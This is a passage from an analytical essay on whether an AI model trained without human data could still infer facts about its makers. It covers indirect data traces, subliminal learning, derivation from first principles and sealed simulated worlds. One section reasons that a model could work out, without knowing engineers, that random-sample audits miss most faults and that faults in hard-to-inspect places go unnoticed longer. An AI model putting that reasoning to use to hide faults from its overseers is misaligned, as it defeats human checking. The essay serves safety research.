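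Human knowledge built into a model counts against the claim that it knows nothing about humans only if that knowledge is about humans. The programmers put in knowledge about Go, and the rotation trick is true of Go boards whether or not anyone is playing.

The same distinction applies to what the program learned. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, which had never trained on a human game. They took the concepts from traditional chess programs, whose makers had written them in by hand. The concepts ranged from whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) to an overall judgement of the position. The researchers trained linear probes to reconstruct each concept from the network's internal activity, in every block and at many points in AlphaZero's training.

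Probes could reconstruct many concepts more accurately from the network's activity than from the board position it received as input, so the network was computing something related to those concepts. Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluations depended mostly on the value of the pieces, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run developed in a very similar way. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstructions were often incomplete and that a probe shows only a correlation, so it cannot establish that the network uses the concept when it chooses a move.

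A passed pawn matters because a pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become a queen. Any strong player who knows that rule has a reason to keep track of passed pawns, and would have the same reason if a nonhuman species had invented chess. This suggests testing any concept found in a model by asking whether a learner with the same task but very different makers would also have arrived at it. If so, the concept is evidence about the task, and finding it in the model does not refute the claim that the model knows nothing about humans. If human players tend to miss long backward knight moves, that would instead be a fact about humans, and a model could not learn it from self-play because no human takes part.

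Three further observations fit this picture:

- AlphaGo Zero worked out many standard human ideas about Go, but in a different order. It understood ladders, capturing sequences that beginners learn early, only late in its training.
- Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting what professionals would play, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. The self-taught program knew more about Go and less about Go players.
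- *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that do not appear in human games, and its researchers worked with four leading grandmasters to see whether people could learn the concepts behind them. They note that AlphaZero judges a position on the assumption that both sides play perfectly, which leaves no room for an opponent's tiredness or nerves.

The game still came from people, and its rules survived because human players found them interesting. The next section discusses this kind of trace.

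### What the design could tell a model about people

Like tuned settings, a design can carry information about people, because developers test the alternatives on human photographs or text. Suppose a developer picks one of 1,000 published architectures and then chooses one of ten values for each of 20 settings. These choices carry at most log₂ 1,000 + 20 log₂ 10 ≈ 76 bits. If engineers had earlier improved the architectures over 100 rounds, each time keeping the best of 1,000 variants, that could add about 1,000 bits, as much as a sentence of 125 letters stored at eight bits per letter.

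Most of those bits would concern which designs train quickly and reliably. The program's code can hold far more information, but auditors can read the code, and a passage about humans would look out of place in it.

Knowledge of particular people and events is the easiest to rule out. Singling out one person from eight billion takes 33 bits, which would fit within the limit, but that information has no way into the design unless someone types it into the code. An engineer who keeps the design that scores best on photographs is not favouring designs that encode the name of a laboratory's director.

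Knowledge of how human minds work, and how to influence them, is detailed and would take many bits to specify. The experiments also give some direct evidence that a learner's design doesn't supply it, since random weights were useless for reading expressions and AlphaGo Zero was worse than a human-trained network at predicting human choices. The risk lies in future designs. Marcus wants AI researchers to build in more, and he says that tasks involving social coalitions may require "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think and intend. A developer who built this in would make the second premise false, even if the training data contained nothing about humans.

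A design can reveal more about what kind of creature its makers are. A network for colour pictures usually has three input channels, for red, green and blue, because human eyes have three types of colour receptor. A perfect reader who knew some physics could infer from this that the makers see only a little of the light around them. It is much less clear that the model could, because there is no reason to give it a description of its own architecture, and in its data, light would simply have three channels. To be safe, a developer can have the simulator measure light in some other number of channels, chosen to suit the physics.

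The fact that someone built the model takes the fewest bits to specify, and some designs come close to including it. AlphaGo Zero's search procedure alternates between the program's moves and an opponent's replies, so B includes the existence of another agent with opposed aims. A language model with special markers for a user's turn has a similar built-in assumption that someone is there to ask it things. Neither design includes the belief that a maker exists, but a capable model could use either as a starting point for inferring one. A program that searches for proofs needs no opponent or user, so its designers can leave both out.

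For a claim about a narrow set of facts, the second premise can survive the objection about design, provided that auditors check the code for built-in agents and the developer tunes the settings on the permitted data. It is harder to establish how quickly the model would learn about humans once it encountered data about them, because a design refined on human data may give it a head start that no list of facts would reveal. A developer could measure this by training two versions of the model on the same human-free data, one with the usual design and one with a design tuned only on simulated data. Both would then learn to recognise faces or predict human choices from the same small set of examples. If the usual design needed far fewer examples, the difference would be a fair estimate of the head start its makers had given it.

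## Inferring humans from indirect traces

If a developer has filtered out text about humans and checked that the learner's design adds nothing about them, the input-side argument still depends on its third premise, that the model cannot infer humans from the remaining data. This premise can fail because of indirect traces, which are features of permitted data that carry information about an excluded subject without mentioning it. For example, time stamps can show when a model's makers sleep. A filter that searches for the subject will usually miss such traces, and the developer may not know they are there. Biologists faced a similar problem decades ago, when they tried to find out what animals know without having learned it.

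### Ducklings that had never heard their mother

A mallard duck calls her ducklings out of the nest after they hatch. They prefer her call to those of other species even if their eggs developed in isolation, where they could not have heard it, so the preference looked innate. But the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb noticed that ducklings start to vocalise before they hatch, so even the isolated ones had heard their own calls. Grossi, Duchesne and Maney (2026), in *Developmental and dynamic systems*, describe how he tested whether this mattered. When he prevented the embryos from vocalising, the preference disappeared. When he also played a chicken's call to silenced, isolated embryos, they preferred the chicken's call.

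The isolated embryo could not hear its mother, but it could hear its own voice, which carried a trace of her species. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on birds that walk and feed themselves soon after hatching, reports that a duck's hearing is tuned so that the little experience an embryo gets is enough to direct it towards the calls of its own kind. Neither this strong inductive bias nor the weak trace in the embryo's voice would have produced that knowledge alone.

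Gottlieb improved on the deprivation experiment, in which a researcher raises an animal without any chance to learn a behaviour and then tests whether it can perform the behaviour anyway. If a songbird raised away from its species sings the usual song the next spring, the song counts as innate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, the founders of ethology, the study of animal behaviour, relied heavily on this method. In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected that the method shows only that the factors the experimenter controlled are not needed for the behaviour to develop. He pointed to behaviours that appeared in isolated animals but depended on feedback from their surroundings.

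The two sides met in Paris the following year, where the German ethologist Otto Koehler defended isolation studies (Kohn, 2024). Tinbergen eventually accepted Lehrman's objection. In 1963 he wrote that the conclusion of a deprivation experiment "can only be formulated correctly in negative terms", by stating which part of the environment had no influence. Grossi and colleagues add that no such experiment can remove every experience, because the laboratory and the animal's own body are environments too.

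A developer who trains a model without text about humans is running a deprivation experiment to show that knowledge could not have appeared, whereas the ethologists wanted to show that it had appeared without experience. Lehrman's objection applies to both, because something they did not remove may have had the same effect as what they removed.

A developer could also use Gottlieb's method, which was to remove a possible trace and then substitute a different one to see whether the preference changed with it. A developer who suspects the time stamps could train one model on shuffled stamps and another on stamps that imply makers who rest every six hours. If the models' guesses about their makers changed accordingly, the stamps would be the source. This method only works for traces that somebody has thought of.

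### A language model that worked out Paris

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can piece together a fact that no training document states. The motivating case was a developer who deletes every mention of a dangerous fact but leaves hints scattered through other documents. The paper calls this ability "inductive out-of-context reasoning", "inductive" because the model has to combine many examples and "out-of-context" because none of them is in its prompt when someone asks about the hidden fact. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on narrow sets of examples.

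| Task | What the training examples showed | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions between a coded city and known cities | Which city the code stood for | GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of four coins | Whether the biased coins favoured one side 70% or 80% of the time | Models trained on the two biases gave different probabilities, which identified the bias for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models |
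| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 functions with meaningless names | The definition of each function | GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions, but struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two functions, with no names | Which two of five possible functions produced them | GPT-3.5 did poorly, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden variables, each 0 or 1, was odd or even | The value of each variable | GPT-3.5 gave the right value an average probability of 80% |

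In the locations task, the researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos codes such as "City 50337". Each training example gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and another place, almost always one of 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away. They added errors of up to 200 km to the distances and rounded the results to the nearest 100 km. After training on 5,045 examples for each coded city, GPT-3.5 predicted distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 km.

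They then asked it questions of a kind it had not trained on, without letting it reason in writing first. It could name the city, and it could often pick out a dish people eat there. Even when the four wrong dishes came from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. The trained model therefore probably identified the cities during fine-tuning, not while it was answering.

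The hints in this task were strong. Knowing that a place is 11,800 km from Santiago, give or take 250 km, rules out about 96% of the Earth's surface, which gives nearly 5 bits of information. Three such distances usually leave an area smaller than France.

In the coins task, a single flip carries only about 0.01 bits of information about whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, if the two biases are equally likely beforehand. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that it takes at least 122 flips to tell the two biases apart with 90% accuracy. When they asked the models directly, all of them favored 80%, including those trained on the 70% coins. But the models trained on the 80% coins favored it more strongly, which let the researchers distinguish the two groups. The weights therefore held some information about a coin's bias even when the model's answer was wrong.

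The parity task is the hardest to handle by filtering documents one at a time. Suppose three hidden variables are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One document says that X1 + X2 + X3 is odd, and another says that X2 + X3 is even. Neither alone carries any information about X1, but together they imply that X1 is 1. A filter that scored each document for information about X1 would give both a score of zero and keep them.

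GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models. On three of them it was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage there was in inferring the hidden facts. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this ability may grow with scale, but they could not be sure because OpenAI may have built and fine-tuned the two models differently. They thought models of the time were unlikely to show it in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning. Both models are now far behind the best, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models could do.

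### What the model already knew

The main limit of the Paris result is that GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris in pretraining, including its location, country and food. Fine-tuning only had to link a new label to this knowledge. The prompt also stated that a company had given code numbers to the world's cities, so the model didn't have to infer that there was a hidden city to identify. Picking one of 1,000 well-known cities takes 10 bits of information, which three of the distances could supply.

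Prior knowledge could also mislead the model. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when the researchers included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Because of this bias, they chose famous cities for the main experiment.

A model that had never read about humans would have no concept of a human to link a trace to, so it would have to build one, which is much harder than choosing from a list. The functions task comes somewhat closer to this. One variant used constants of up to 1,000, and the models still did well on functions such as x + 883. They had probably seen few examples of that function, but they had learned both addition and the number, and could combine them. A model trained on simulated biology might likewise combine "animal", "daily rest" and "maker" into the idea of a maker that sleeps, without having seen that idea before.

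*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested a related ability, using facts learned in training to infer the best explanation of some evidence. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on descriptions of three invented chatbots but on no conversations with them. Pangolin always answered in German, Albatross gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl used words that begin with vowels. The researchers then put sample replies in GPT-4o's prompt, as if it had written them, and asked for its name. It became more likely to call itself Pangolin after seeing replies in German. It failed to identify the other two, and seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to give that name. It was better at describing a chatbot's behaviour than at naming the chatbot.

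So even a model that had read a description of each suspect usually failed to recognise the right one. The experiment is still relevant to the claim that a model does not know who made it. If a developer left a description of a company's training methods in the data, the model might recognise those methods while being trained with them.

All these models had read a lot of human text before the experiments began. The models that Rathi and Radford trained from scratch without medicine are a closer comparison. Their near-chance scores on medical exams suggest that models of that size did not reconstruct much medicine from the biology left in their data. But the exams test many details that nobody could work out from general biology, such as which drug treats which disease. It is much simpler to infer that a model has makers, or that they sleep.

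AlphaZero, by contrast, suggests that a network can form a concept nobody gave it, such as the passed pawn, when the concept helps with its training task. A developer therefore needs to know whether a model of the people who made the permitted data would help the network predict that data. Such a model would be useless for predicting collisions between simulated particles, but it might help a little in predicting which theorem comes next in a textbook, because people decided the order.

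### Puzzles, rooms and molecules

Even abstract puzzles carry traces of their designers. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest in *Thoughts on Human Models* that this is especially true if the designers have tuned the puzzles to stand for problems that people care about. For example, a collection of number puzzles might be written in base ten, fit on a printed page, and run from easy to hard. A reader who solved them all instantly could still infer from their order what strains the memory of whoever graded them.

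Kumar and Garrabrant refer to work by Rohin Shah, who criticized their proposal, as mentioned earlier. In 2019 Shah and colleagues published *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, which starts from the observation that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. Suppose someone tells a robot to cross a room but doesn't mention a vase on the shortest path. The vase is still intact even though people walk through the room every day, which suggests that they have been taking care to avoid it, so the robot should too.

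The reasoning follows Bayes' rule. If θ stands for what the people want and s for the state of the room, then

P(θ | s) ∝ P(θ) × Σ P(path | θ),

where the sum runs over every past course of action that would have ended in s. Preferences that make the present state likely gain probability, and those that make it surprising lose it. Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that people care about the vase or don't. If they don't, each crossing has a 2% chance of breaking it, and it survives 100 crossings with a probability of about 13%. If they do, it survives with a probability of 99%. An intact vase then raises the probability that they care from 50% to about 88%.

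Shah and colleagues wanted robots to learn from indirect traces of people, so the information in those traces was useful to them. But their method assumes that a person with preferences has been acting in the room, and it requires knowledge of how actions change the room. They tested it in small, simplified worlds. A model without the concept of a person would detect only that an object had not fallen over. If it had a concept of agents in general, it could reach much the same conclusion as the robot.

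Human habits also leave traces in scientific data. In the same year, Xiwen Jia and colleagues published *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, a study of reactions that use amines, a class of nitrogen compounds, to make crystals. A small share of the available amines accounted for most of the reported crystals. When the researchers ran experiments with randomly chosen amines and conditions, an amine's popularity did not predict whether the reaction worked, so chemists seem to have been choosing amines out of habit and by following each other.

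A model could detect the bias only if it knew enough chemistry to see that the popular choices were no better than the rest. It could then conclude that something other than chemistry had decided which reactions were in its data. Training a model to be better at chemistry therefore makes it better at detecting this kind of trace. The same study also points to a remedy, which is to train on randomly chosen experiments. Machine-learning models trained on the smaller set of random experiments made better predictions than models trained on the larger set that people had chosen.

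For the late-2025 paper *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, researchers trained a classifier to guess from a molecule's structure which chemist had made it, and the right chemist was often among its top guesses. A second model, given only those guesses and the name of a protein, was about as good at predicting whether the molecule would act on that protein as a simple model given the structure. Chemists' styles show in their molecules and help with a purely chemical prediction, which is a reason for a network to learn them.

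However, the classifier was trained with the authors' names as labels. A model trained on the structures alone could learn that molecules fall into families with different styles, but not that a person is responsible for each family. Of the four kinds of fact about humans, such data are mostly relevant to whether the model's data had makers, and they contain little information about how to influence those makers.

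### Numbers that passed on a liking for owls

Some traces would not make sense even to a person who knew where to look. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only numbers in the expected format and trained a second model, the student, on them. The student also came to favour owls. Similar experiments transferred harmful behaviour, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

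The effect depends on a condition that is easy to overlook. It appeared when teacher and student had started from the same model, and the researchers did not observe it when the two had started from different ones. A short calculation shows why. Let w be the shared starting weights and w + d the teacher's weights, where d is the small change that gave it the liking for owls. Let J be the matrix that says how each output changes as each weight changes, for whatever inputs the student trains on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

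ηJᵀJd,

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the inputs are about. The two networks must start from the same weights because the same matrix J has to describe both. If they started from different weights, a change that produced a liking for owls in one would not be expected to produce it in the other. Cloud and colleagues proved a more careful version of this result. Like the calculation, their proof covers only small changes. It also assumes that the student imitates the teacher's outputs directly, whereas the student language models in their main experiments saw only text sampled from the teacher.

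The effect also appeared in a small image classifier trained from scratch. The student trained only on random noise, learning to reproduce some extra outputs of the teacher that had nothing to do with classifying digits. It could then recognise many handwritten digits, although it had never trained on one. This worked only if the two networks had started with the same random weights. Unlike the student that learned to prefer owls, this one had no earlier knowledge of digits.

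In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, also from 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect in language models to a small set of tokens that teachers with different preferences would have written differently. When they excluded these tokens from training, most of the effect disappeared. They describe the effect as fragile because rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

The condition is reassuring for a model that knows nothing about humans. The model starts from its own random weights, so number sequences from an ordinary language model should not give it that model's hidden traits. If a developer started from the weights of a model trained on human text, the argument from training data would already have failed. The remaining risk is that a developer trains two models from the same random seed, one with human data and one without, and uses the first to write or grade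 examples for the second. Using a different seed for each model is an easy precaution, but it blocks only this route, and ordinary traces of humans in the examples would still get through.

### How much a million weak traces can carry

One trace may be harmless, but a corpus contains a great many documents. Suppose there are a million, and each carries 0.001 bits about some set of facts F. Suppose also that the documents are independent given F, meaning that for someone who already knows F, reading one document is no help in predicting another. Then

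I(F; D₁, …, Dₙ) ≤ I(F; D₁) + … + I(F; Dₙ).

The left side is the uncertainty about all the documents together, minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows F. The uncertainty about all the documents together is at most the sum of the uncertainties about each one, and is less if the documents repeat one another. Because the documents are independent given F, the uncertainty that remains is exactly the sum of what remains for each one. Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives the inequality.

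At 0.001 bits each, the million documents carry at most 1,000 bits. Singling out one living person takes about 33 bits, which 33,000 such documents could in principle provide. Dismissing each document because 0.001 bits is negligible would therefore be a serious mistake.

The corpus may hold far less than the limit, because its documents may all bear on the same fact. Suppose some feature appears in 51.9% of documents if the makers sleep and in 48.1% if they don't. Each document then gives about 0.001 bits on the question. A careful reader could answer correctly 90% of the time after roughly 1,200 documents, and 99% of the time after 3,900. The other 996,000 would add almost nothing, because a yes-or-no fact never holds more than 1 bit. If the corpus were instead divided among 250 unrelated yes-or-no facts, a reader could answer each with 99% accuracy, for a total of about 230 bits. Those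 answers would describe the makers in detail as a species, but identifying one person would require documents that depend on that person.

Information in the documents may also be unusable, in the sense that a model fails to learn it. Training rewards better predictions, and weak traces improve them very little. If each document has 1,000 tokens and the model needs 2 bits on average to predict each one, the whole corpus takes 2 billion bits to predict. Knowing F would save at most 1,000 of them, or one part in two million. In the coins task, knowing the bias saved about one part in 80, so the success there doesn't show that a model would pick up traces as faint as these. It might, since large models learn many rare things, so it isn't safe to assume that a model is too weak to notice them.

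The total can also exceed the sum when the independence condition fails. It fails in the parity example because both documents depend on X2 and X3. Real documents often share hidden causes, such as a common author, editor or instrument, so an auditor who adds up the information about humans in each document can get a figure that is much too low.

To keep the limit for a million independent documents below 1 bit, each document would have to carry less than a millionth of a bit. A feature that faint would shift a 50% frequency by about 0.06 percentage points, and an auditor would need more than a million documents to detect it with 90% accuracy, even after guessing which feature to examine. Sampling the corpus therefore can't verify a limit this low. The developer has to argue from how the data was produced, as Jia and colleagues could when they chose their experiments at random. If a random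 number generator picks every setting of a simulation, the individual settings carry no information about whoever wrote it. People still choose what to simulate and the range for each setting, but auditors can check those choices by reading the simulator's code.

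## Deriving facts about humans from first principles

Suppose a developer has satisfied the first three premises: a random number generator picked the simulator's settings, auditors read the code, and nobody tuned the design on human data. The input-side argument still depends on the fourth premise, that the model cannot derive the missing facts by reasoning alone. Controlling the training data cannot guarantee this. The limit on what the weights can hold does not help either, because a fact that a perfect reasoner could work out counts as zero bits toward that limit.

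Some facts about humans are derivable, meaning they follow by reasoning from what the developer let the model learn. Others are contingent, meaning they could have been otherwise, and a model can learn them only from evidence that depends on them. For example, geometry implies that there are exactly five regular solids, but not who first proved this. People disagree about how much a very capable reasoner could work out from very little evidence.

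### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known argument that a great deal can be derived from first principles is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the story, people are much cleverer than they are now, and the stars begin to change brightness, one star per second. The changes stop after about a month and a half, having delivered 4,194,304 bits. Physicists and cryptographers work out that the bits form a grid, and many come to think it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. They check this by showing bright students only the first 32 rows and seeing how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

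A second grid arrives ten years later and shows that some of the objects have moved. A third gives information about acceleration, and the fifth looks almost exactly as everyone expected. The people in the story stand for an AI, and the slow aliens who sent the grids stand for its makers.

The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Each bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability.
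2. A bit gives some information about anything with which it has even the slightest correlation.
3. People come nowhere near the limit that these two facts set, and a reasoner with far more computing power would come closer.

Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. He thinks it might guess general relativity from the first frame if it could also see a bent blade of grass.

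He takes the limit from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer could run and gives the simpler ones more weight. In a common form,

P(h | D) ∝ 2^(−K(h)) × P(D | h),

where D is the evidence and K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses the hypothesis h. A theory that takes ten more bits to write down than its rival starts out about 1,000 times less probable, and it catches up only if it predicts the evidence about 1,000 times better. Nobody can carry the method out, because it needs infinite computing power.

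Most of the bits in a webcam picture of an apple describe its skin and the lighting, and have almost nothing to do with gravity. Counting bits is therefore weak support for Yudkowsky's claim, even though an uncompressed picture of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits each, has about 7.4 million bits and general relativity takes far fewer to write down.

### The simpler wrong theory

titotal, a pseudonymous blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, addresses this gap in a reply to Yudkowsky, *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* (2023). titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the frames would make the theories probable. They accept that a reasoner might invent the equations through idle play, as mathematicians invent geometries. But a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's law without deducing it, and titotal cares whether anyone could use the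 information in the frames.

titotal grants that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two pictures, patterns near its centre move further than those near its edge. Some disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. From this, a reasoner could guess that the red patch is a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame allows it to consider acceleration. After that, each frame adds less, and the two-thousandth adds almost nothing to the first 1,999.

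Under Newton's law of gravitation, all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other, so they look like evidence against the law to someone who has never heard of the Earth. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, the law gives a pull of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. titotal's figure is more than ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, but no webcam could detect either movement. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple's gravity does. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a special balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

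The frames also fit many other theories. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or objects might speed up unless something stops them. To prefer Newton's explanation, the reasoner would have to suppose that there is an unseen object far below the scene, about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it. General relativity is even harder to reach, and titotal sees no reason to consider it while simpler physics explains every observation.

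Solomonoff induction quantifies this difficulty by halving a theory's prior probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. Suppose that "everything falls at the same constant acceleration" takes 40 fewer bits to write down than Newton's law together with a hidden Earth. Newton's theory then starts out about a trillion times less probable. Its relative probability rises only if it predicts some frame better, and over a fall of two metres the two theories disagree about the acceleration by less than one part in a million. If the camera cannot register that difference, more frames will not change the theories' relative probability.

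Astronomers themselves once settled on a simpler but wrong theory. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports an argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind about a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, the one known anomaly in Newton's physics. Astronomers explained it with a hidden planet, Vulcan. Zahavy thinks an AI trained to reduce its prediction errors would also have added a planet and left space and time alone. Einstein, though, found the right theory before anyone had made the observations that persuaded other physicists. According to Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), his calculation gave Mercury's unexplained shift, about 43 arcseconds per century, with nothing adjusted to fit. But he started from centuries of careful measurement, which is far more data than three frames. The same article points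 out that consistent mathematics can describe a universe that is not ours, so someone still has to check a theory against observations.

Yudkowsky and titotal can both be right, because their claims need different premises. To consider general relativity as a hypothesis, a reasoner needs only to search an enormous number of theories, provided the true one is simple enough to turn up early. To believe it, the reasoner also needs evidence that distinguishes it from its rivals. Yudkowsky states that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has exactly zero correlation. titotal's case rests on the premise that simpler theories predict the same frames to within the camera's accuracy, and several simpler theories do so for the apples.

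A model that has worked out a list of a trillion possible makers, including humans, still doesn't know anything about humans. But 40 bits of evidence would be enough to identify humans as its makers. This connects the third and fourth premises, because the more possibilities a model can work out for itself, the smaller the indirect trace it needs to choose between them.

### What the inhabitants of a sealed world could work out

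The pictures in titotal's post were computer graphics, and the programs that made them contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. At best, a reasoner could learn from them how the animation works. This is an advantage of the virtual world that Kumar and Garrabrant suggested, because a developer can choose which world the model sees.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), asked what happens when machines become more intelligent than people and build machines more intelligent still. In a 2009 talk, he had proposed a safe way to let this happen. A blog report of the talk, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), lists his rules: create the AI in a simulated world, allow no "red pills", allow no external input, and go slowly. The red pill comes from *The Matrix*, where taking one shows the hero that his world is a simulation. People would create and monitor the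 simulated world, so information could flow out of it but not in.

The rules keep out clues, but some conclusions can be reached without them. Replying to Chalmers, Prinz (2013) argued that if we could create virtual copies of ourselves, we might be such copies now and could not tell. He thinks we probably are if superintelligence is inevitable. In his view, superintelligent beings could simulate whole worlds and would want to, partly because comparing simulated worlds would help them choose what to do. If the inhabitants of each real world ran nine simulated worlds with populations as large as their own, nine out of ten minds would be simulated.

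The inhabitants of Chalmers's world could reason the same way without finding a red pill. They would need to know that a computer can run a mind and have some reason to think that others would build one. A model that helps to design AI systems would know both, but one that had learned only number theory might know neither. The argument also assumes that the outside world resembles the one inside, which the inhabitants cannot confirm. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that someone probably made the world, not what the makers are like, such as whether they have hands.

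### From makers to names

Reasoning can raise a model's confidence in a fact F only to the level its knowledge supports, which is P(F | T), where T is everything the model has learned. A model that has studied biology might conclude with 90% confidence that its makers need regular rest. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, and more reasoning could not reduce it unless the model found something in T that it had overlooked.

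The easiest fact for the model to deduce is that someone built it. Prinz's argument is one way to reach this conclusion. The model could also reason from its training, which rewards some answers and penalises others. This does not prove that it has a maker, because natural selection also favours some behaviours over others without anyone intending it. But natural selection would be an odd explanation for a world in which every task is a clearly stated theorem. A model that knows how machines learn could become almost certain that it has a maker. It might never consider the question, because its reward for proving theorems does not depend on its opinion about who set them. But developers cannot rely on this, so they should not include the existence of a maker among the facts the model lacks.

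Some facts about what kind of creature the makers are also follow from general principles. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of memory,

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T here is the temperature. Makers who live under the same physics therefore have a limited computing budget. A model could also infer that its makers find its tasks hard or expensive, since otherwise they would have had little reason to build it. These two inferences suggest that the makers cannot check everything the model does.

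Whether the makers have two eyes, live in groups or sleep at night depends on their history, but a model that knew real physics and chemistry could still narrow the possibilities. It might guess, for example, that its makers are built from carbon compounds and see light that their atmosphere lets through. A developer could block such guesses by giving the simulator physics that differ from ours, because the model's conclusions would then apply to the wrong universe. However, the model could not then design anything that has to work in the real one.

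Most facts about how human minds work, and how to influence them, are also contingent. People fear losses more than they value equal gains, or trust an explanation because its author sounds confident, as a result of one evolutionary history among very many possible ones. The order of discovery in *That Alien Message* is consistent with this. The people in the story infer the aliens' physics from a few grids, but they start on the aliens' psychology only millennia later, after watching creatures with tentacles try to teach them a word for "rock". They conclude from this behaviour that the aliens are not very bright and probably evolved asexually.

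Suppose people's judgments of designs depend on 40 yes-or-no traits, and a model can use general theory to guess each one correctly 70% of the time. If the traits are independent, the chance of getting all 40 right is about one in 1.6 million. A model that derived a complete human psychology this way would almost certainly get some of it wrong.

A model does not need a complete understanding of human psychology to deceive someone, because every checker with limited time shares some weaknesses. If engineers inspect one design in a hundred, chosen at random, they will miss a single faulty design 99% of the time. A theorem prover could derive this from probability alone, without any information about engineers. It could also derive that a fault will probably go undetected for longer in a place that is hard to inspect than in an easy one. The audit argument for leaving out human models relies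 on the auditors' judgement being independent of the system, and training-data controls protect that argument least against these general weaknesses.

By contrast, a model cannot derive names, dates and particular events from first principles. Theory does not make one laboratory director's name more likely than another, so even a century of thought would supply none of the 33 bits needed to identify one living person. A model could print every possible string of ten letters, and some director's surname would probably be among them, but the model could not tell which one it was. For these facts, the fourth premise holds however capable the model is.

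### Discoveries kept from old models

Researchers can test derivation directly with historical language models, by keeping a discovery out of a model's training data and seeing whether the model makes it. Levine and colleagues repeat Demis Hassabis's question of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis is the head of Google DeepMind.

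Michael Hla, who publishes his models under the name mhla, tried a version of this for quantum physics in 2026. He used GPT-1900, one of the models that Luo and colleagues later tested, which has 3.29 billion weights and learned from 22 billion tokens of text. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version he trained to work out why nineteenth-century physics could not explain certain experiments, including ones on the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the radiation from hot objects, and radioactive decay. It scored 0.58 on a set of such problems, presumably out of 1, and a later version did better. Hla's description does not include the marking rule, so the score does not show how often the model anticipated quantum theory and how often it only noticed that something was wrong.

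The questions contain information, because whoever picked these experiments knew which of the many puzzles of 1900 would turn out to matter. Picking three experiments out of 1,000 conveys about 27 bits. Calling them contradictions also tells the model that it shouldn't look for an ordinary explanation, something physicists at the time had to find out for themselves.

Reinforcement learning, the training that adjusts a model towards answers that earn a high reward, may have taught it more. Hla used REINFORCE, an old and simple method. In its usual form, each answer changes the weights by

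η (r − b) × gradient of log P(answer),

where η is the learning rate, r is the reward for that answer and b is a typical reward. The reward cannot put new sentences into the model. It can only make an answer that the model already gives more or less common, but that can be enough. Suppose the untrained model writes that light comes in fixed amounts once in 1,000 attempts, among many other guesses, and rewards make it write this nearly every time. The model supplied the sentence, and the rewards supplied about ten bits that selected it. Whoever designs a reward for good explanations of the photoelectric effect knows which explanation turned out to be right. The trained model's answer would then be more like the monkey's page after an editor had been through the pile.

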